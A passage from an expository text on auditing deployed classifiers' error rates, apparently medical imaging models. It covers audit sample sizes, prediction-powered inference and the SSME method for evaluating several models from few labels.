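With 400 audited answers, collected over several days, and an error rate of 4.375%, the margin of error is 2.0 percentage points. Halving it would take 1,600 audited answers in total.

An audit with a margin of 2 points can still detect many serious failures. Under the broader definition of the disease, an audit of 400 answers would find about 55 errors instead of 17 or 18. The hospital could also spread the audit out, checking 20 answers a day and investigating if it finds 10 or more errors in five days. This alarm would go off in about 1% of five-day periods if the selective risk were 4.375%, and in about 90% if it were 13.75%.

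Checking more of the doubtful answers makes the audit slightly more precise. The best split of 400 checks is about 142 from the 500 answers at confidence 0.99 and 258 from the 300 at 0.90. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes gives a margin of error of 1.7 points instead of 2.0. However, this split relies on the confidence scores, which are part of what the audit is meant to test. Auditing only the answers at 0.90 would leave five-eighths of the model's answers unchecked.

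*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that matches new inputs to earlier ones step by step as the population changes and carries the labels forward. Errors can build up, so the method requests labels when the uncertainty of its estimate passes a threshold, starting with the inputs that contribute most to that uncertainty. An input contributes a lot when the earlier cases matched to it have contradictory labels. This saves labelling effort, but if all the matched cases have the same outdated label, the measured uncertainty is zero and the method requests no labels. A small random audit would cover that case.

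### Combining an audit with the confidence scores

A hospital with a few hundred audited scans also has confidence scores for many thousands of others. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. Applied to the error rate, with N unlabelled inputs and a random sample of n labelled ones, the estimate is

R̂ = (1/N) Σ ê(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Lⱼ − ê(xⱼ)),

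where ê(x) is the estimated pointwise error and L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The first term is the average estimated error over the unlabelled inputs. The second is the average amount by which those estimates were too low on the labelled inputs.

The corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the confidence scores are. After the definition of the disease is broadened, the selective risk estimated from the scores is still 4.375%. The error rate in the audit is about 13.75%, which is 9.375 points higher. Adding this difference to the score-based estimate raises it to 13.75%.

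Good scores make the estimate more precise, but the gain can be small. Suppose the hospital audits 400 of all its scans at random, including the ones the model would withhold, and ê(x) is exactly right. The margin of error falls from 3.0 points to 2.7, as if the hospital had labelled about 485 scans instead of 400. Most of the uncertainty remains because even an exact error probability doesn't determine whether a given answer is wrong. With the shuffled scores from an earlier section, the estimate from 400 labels would be only as precise as one from about 340 labels without scores, because the shuffled scores add noise. Multiplying ê(x) by a suitable factor between 0 and 1 in both terms can prevent this loss.

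The usual version assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the target population, so, as Ulichney and Coston point out, it doesn't handle selective labels or covariate shift. A hospital that knows how likely each scan was to get a label can correct for this as they do, by dividing each scan's term in the second sum by that probability. It could then combine the labels of withheld scans with a random audit of the answered ones.

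### Several models and a few labels

Hospitals often have several models to choose from, and can compare the models' scores with one another as well as with the labels. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SSME, which needs a small labelled sample, a larger unlabelled one and every model's scores on both.

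SSME models the scores as a mixture of distributions, one for each true label. It fits the mixture by expectation-maximisation, as Dawid and Skene did for observers' answers, but the labelled inputs keep their known labels throughout. Unlike Dawid and Skene's model, SSME uses the full scores rather than only the final answers, and it doesn't require the models' errors to be independent.

Suppose two models give an online comment scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for being toxic, and the fitted mixture implies that 95% of comments with such scores are toxic. SSME then draws the comment's label at random many times, with a 95% chance of "toxic" each time, and averages each model's performance over the draws. A model that calls the comment toxic is right in about 95% of the draws, so its estimated pointwise error is 0.05. The same fit could therefore also help decide when to abstain.

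Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on hospital records, online comments, molecules and two kinds of text classification, with 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Its performance estimates had errors 5.1 times smaller than those from the labelled examples alone and 2.4 times smaller than those of the next best method. The labelled examples alone are a weak baseline with samples this small, because for a model with 90% accuracy, an estimate from 20 labels has a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points.

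Their theory explains why a few labels can be enough. They assume that the scores within each class follow bell curves and are independent given the label. The bound on the error has two parts. The first comes from locating the two groups of scores, and it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of unlabelled inputs. The second comes from working out which group has which label, the naming problem that Steinhardt and Liang solved by assuming a roughly accurate model. This part shrinks exponentially as labelled inputs are added. Adding another classifier improves the bound only if it separates the classes well enough to outweigh the difficulty of fitting one more dimension.

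*Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) earlier estimated a single classifier's performance in a similar way and gave a range for each estimate. It warned that when one class is rare, a few individual labels can noticeably change the measured performance, even with several thousand items.

Shared mistakes remain a problem for SSME. If every model confidently makes the same mistake on 2% of the inputs, a sample of 100 labels will contain about two examples of it, and a sample of 20 will probably contain none. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same population. A hospital would violate this assumption if it gave the method only labels from withheld scans. The hospital would need to draw the labelled sample at random from all its scans, including those the model answered with high confidence.
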